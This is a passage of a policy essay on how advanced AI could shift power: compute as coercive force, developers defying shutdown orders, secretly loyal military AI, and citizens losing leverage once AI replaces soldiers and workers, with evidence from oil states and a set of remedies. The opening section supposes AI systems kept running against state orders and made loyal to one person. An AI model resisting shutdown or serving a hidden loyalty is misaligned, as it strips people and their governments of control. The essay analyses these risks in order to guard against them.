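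Their argument is about what people could do with AI far more capable than today's, so past coups provide little direct evidence for it. They also put less weight on chips than on who commands the AI. An executive who owned no compute but had secretly made an army's software loyal to him could be more dangerous than the company that owned the data centre.

### When compute would become force

Compute would become a kind of force if its holder could use it to hurt others, or to protect itself, without a state's permission. The holder would first need software that can coerce others. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that AI can already do part of what coercion requires. The evidence would be stronger if, in independent tests, a model entered well-defended systems and stayed there while skilled defenders tried to remove it. A company that controlled large numbers of armed drones, and could use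 them without a government's approval, would more clearly have this kind of force.

The holder would also need to be able to keep the software running after being ordered to stop. Anthropic switched off its best models on the day it received such an order, and no leading developer has openly defied one. Open defiance lasting weeks would be a clear sign that this had changed. Earlier signs might include large clusters that can run for months without outside power or spare parts, training that inspectors miss because it is spread across many small sites, and copies of model weights in countries that would refuse to shut them down.

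A company that could do both of these things would be dangerous in the way an armed gang is, but a state with equally good AI could probably defeat it. To overpower the state, the company would need the kind of lead Cotra describes. Outside evaluators could check for such a lead by regularly comparing each developer's best internal model with the best model available to everyone else. A gap that grew from months of progress to years would support her argument, while a gap that stayed small as AI took over more of the research would count against it. Public benchmarks are not enough for this comparison because they leave out models that companies keep to themselves.

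A company could also gain power over a state that depends on it. This dependence is easier to measure, since a government can test how long its agencies would take to replace a supplier. In 2026, American agencies needed between a few days and about six months to stop using Claude. If a defence ministry could not replace its main AI supplier within a year, or could not operate without it in the meantime, that supplier would have a power to refuse much like the one armies have had.

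## Whether people keep a say if AI replaces soldiers and workers

As governments come to depend on AI in place of soldiers and workers, ordinary people may lose the leverage they have from being able to refuse to fight or work, while the companies that supply the AI may gain leverage from being able to withhold it. A government with less to fear from mutinies and strikes has one less reason to let people vote.

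### How governments' need for people protects rights

The argument is that governments have needed large numbers of people to fight, work and pay taxes. Refusal could do governments serious harm, so rulers often gave political rights in return for cooperation. AI could eventually do most of the fighting and the work, and governments could tax its owners instead of taxing wages. Refusal would then do a government little harm, so political rights would lose one of their supports, though they might still have others.

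In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to economies and cultures as well as states. They think people keep institutions working in human interests partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, but perhaps more because institutions cannot run without them. A government cannot treat its soldiers and police, or the communities they come from, too badly, because the soldiers and police might overthrow it or let someone else do it. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Competition could remove these checks without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state with human soldiers may fall behind a rival with automated ones.

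Their argument depends most on the premise that institutions have reliably served people *only* because they needed them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody has ever seen a society whose institutions didn't need people. That may be why people overlook this need, but it also means nobody has tested the premise directly.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, relies more on history. He reviewed research on why democracies arose and lasted, and his main premise is that rulers widened the vote because they needed willing soldiers and, later, educated workers. He adds that democracies survived partly because they outperformed their rivals. One study he cites found that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could not process enough information to plan its economy well, and AI might remove that handicap for future autocrats.

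The historical premise is open to doubt. Von Knebel sets revolutions aside and looks at changes that rulers led or helped along. He judges that fear of revolt was probably not the main cause of democracy, largely because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. But a crowd or a general strike can threaten a government without guns, and he also cites work that explains reform in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany as an attempt to prevent unrest. If fear of revolt did matter, AI could weaken this support for democracy too, by helping governments watch dissidents and break up protests. It could also strengthen it, if cheap autonomous weapons spread to rebels.

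The legal scholar Stephen Holmes argues in *The AI curse* (2026) that AI could weaken people's position just by making the powerful less dependent on them, even if people remained useful. He does not think companies' need for customers would protect people, because in an automated economy they could sell to foreigners, governments or households living on state payments.

How much leverage people lose depends on which jobs remain as well as how many. If human work produces 60 per cent of a country's output, a strike by one worker in ten cuts output by about 6 per cent. If the human share fell to 5 per cent, the same strike would cut output by 0.5 per cent. But the machines might still depend on some human jobs, such as repairing the electricity grid, and a strike by a few thousand of those workers could then stop nearly all production. Automation could therefore give a small group more leverage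 than any union has now while leaving almost everyone else with none.

### Evidence from states that live on oil

The closest existing cases are what political scientists call rentier states, which live on oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them as a warning about AI, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little control over the government. The Gulf monarchies therefore illustrate the risk of people losing their say better than the risk of them losing their income.

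Researchers disagree about whether oil keeps countries undemocratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, thought that earlier studies had confused the effects of oil with those of other differences between countries, so they compared each country with itself over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. Of the 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 tended to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. A statistical model covering 163 countries linked more oil income to slightly more democracy.

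Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data but reached a different conclusion by allowing the effect of oil to change around 1980. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced new contracts on the companies. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

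From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as fast. The comparison also explains Haber and Menaldo's finding that many oil states grew more democratic. Those states did, but much more slowly than countries without oil.

The effect in Andersen and Ross's model is modest and depends on the year chosen for the break. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break is set at 1980, and by 4.7 points if at 1984. They think the cause was that governments began to receive the money, but say they cannot prove it.

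Their result is more persuasive than the earlier one because it compares oil states with others and fits the history of who got the profits. But it mostly concerns whether autocracies become democracies, while the question about AI is whether people who already have a say will keep it. Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil had no effect on existing democracies on average, though von Knebel cites one in which oil economies were more likely to slide back into authoritarian rule. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Masi and colleagues (2024) found that income from resources such as oil weakens a state's ability to collect taxes, except where institutions limit executive power. They measured taxation rather than democracy, but their result also suggests that institutions can prevent some of the damage.

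The comparison with oil could understate the danger from AI, since a ruler with oil still needs human soldiers, police and officials. It could also overstate the danger, because much of the new wealth from AI is going to companies in a long-established democracy. If Andersen and Ross are right about the cause, the danger begins when that wealth starts to fund the government. That could happen if the government nationalises AI companies or replaces income tax with a tax on AI.

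### How much governments still depend on people

The US government was still far from relying on AI for its revenue in 2025. In the fiscal year that ended that September, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of federal revenue, mostly from wages but partly from investments. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American GDP at about 60 per cent, where it had stayed for more than a century.

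Replacing workers could at first cost governments money. In the model from *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation increases deficits because governments tax labour more heavily than capital. Automation also makes public services relatively more expensive, since they rely more on human workers and probably automate more slowly. Governments would therefore have a financial reason to care about lost jobs, at least until they found a way to tax AI instead.

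Employers had not replaced workers with AI on a large scale by late 2025. In October of that year, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution reported that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet spread. Young workers were the main exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in US payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to employment in less exposed occupations. Interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain part of that fall, and AI would have to replace far more workers before employers could ignore a strike.

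Armies have shrunk, but mostly for reasons other than AI. The US active-duty force fell from 3.5 million in 1968 to about 1.3 million now, and nearly all of that drop came by 2000. Holmes writes that professionals, contractors and drones increasingly fight wars. Ukraine has used drones on a huge scale, yet it lowered its conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024, and its president put the size of its forces at 880,000 in January 2025. In July 2025 one of its brigades said it had taken a Russian position and prisoners using only drones and ground robots. People operated the machines remotely, so the attack still needed soldiers but kept them out of danger.

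These figures are evidence that governments still needed people in 2025. They are little help in predicting how long that will last, because AI has improved quickly since then and employers and armies take time to adopt it.

### Why rights might outlast the need for people

Rights can outlast the need that helped create them. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18, largely because it was drafting men too young to vote. It ended the draft in 1973, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has been a democracy for more than seventy years, so democracy does not require a mass army. Once people have a right, they can also use courts, parties and unions to defend it.

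But Americans and Costa Ricans kept working and paying taxes, and their governments kept relying on human police. Human soldiers in a small professional army can also refuse to fire on a crowd. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that even a dictator needs supporters, who may desert. A fully automated force loyal to one ruler would remove this check, and no democracy has ever existed alongside such a force.

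Legal protection also depends on the people who enforce it. A court ruling against a government takes effect because officials carry it out, sometimes against their superiors' wishes. If AI systems replaced those officials, a ruling would matter only if the systems obeyed the court rather than the ruler. Whether the law still protected people would depend largely on how developers trained the systems and who could change them.

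Others doubt that machines could control a population at all. Destroying an army is much easier than governing a hostile country, as the United States learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. Police need witnesses and informers, and a few people with explosives can cut power lines and block roads. On this view, governments will always need the consent of most of the people they rule.

This is probably true of a ruler who wants a productive population. A ruler who wanted only mines, power stations and data centres could guard those and neglect everyone else. Such a ruler would still face sabotage, and might find it easier to win people's consent than to guard thousands of miles of cable. But better surveillance would make it easier to rule without consent, and a ruler prepared to drive people off the land or kill them would need their consent even less. The need for consent therefore makes repression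 harder, but how much harder depends on the technology and on the ruler's aims.

### What could replace the power to refuse

If a say belongs to those who can enforce or block a decision, full automation would end most people's claim to one and transfer it to whoever controlled the chips, models and electricity. A claim based on contribution would last somewhat longer, because people who had already fought or worked would keep theirs, but their grandchildren might never have the chance to earn one.

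If AI replaced soldiers and workers, people would still have a moral claim to a say because decisions about AI would still affect them. Mill's argument that the weak need the vote most would apply to more people. But a moral claim can be ignored, so people would need some other protection as well. The main proposals differ considerably in what they would give people.

| Proposal | What people would get | How they could lose it |
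|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Income | The government cuts the payments |
| Shares in AI companies | Income, and votes if the shares carry them | New shares dilute theirs, or insiders hold shares with more votes |
| A share of the compute itself | Machines they could use or switch off | The machines go out of date, or the state seizes them |
| Legal limits on automated forces | Soldiers and police who can refuse orders | The government repeals or ignores the law |
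| Local permission for data centres | A veto on new sites | A higher authority overrules it |

Cash payments would prevent poverty but give people nothing to withhold from the government. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people living on such payments would depend on the government more than it depended on them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could. Alaskans could defend the dividend because they had the vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to restore the full payment.

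A tax on AI has the same problem. *Position* proposes taxing tokens, the pieces of text that models process, and argues that governments must act before they lose their reason to care about citizens. Acting early makes sense because voters still have leverage. But if the tax succeeded, the government would come to rely on AI companies for revenue, which is the situation *Position* warns about. Putting the money into a fund that citizens owned directly, and that was legally protected from ministers, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

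Shares with votes would give people some influence over companies, but an ordinary shareholding may count for little, as the founders' 50.1 per cent vote at Anthropic shows. Ownership can also bring less power over time. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost its dominance to entrepreneurs. A public fund that held shares in today's leading companies might own very little of the industry ten years later unless it kept buying.

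Public ownership of compute comes closer to restoring the power to refuse, because whoever holds the machines can stop them. It works only if the public's share is large enough to matter and citizens, not just ministers, help control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. That would make it harder for one government to dominate the others but would not by itself protect people from their own government.

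Legal limits on automated forces address the most dangerous loss, which is the loss of soldiers and police who can refuse orders. A law could require a human officer to carry out every arrest and every use of force against citizens, or require several independent officials to authorise any domestic use of armed machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, since a country that accepts them may fall behind its rivals. This objection is much stronger for armies than for police. A country that keeps human soldiers might lose a war to one with better machines, but keeping its police human gives foreign rivals little advantage. But a government could turn its military drones on its own people, so the rules for police would need to cover those drones too.

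Some people already have leverage because data centres need local permission. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their area, including 48 per cent who strongly opposed it. Holmes cautions that the federal government could overrule local authorities or seize land. A community's leverage also drops sharply once the site is running. It could keep some influence by asking for a permanent voting share in the data centre before approving the building.
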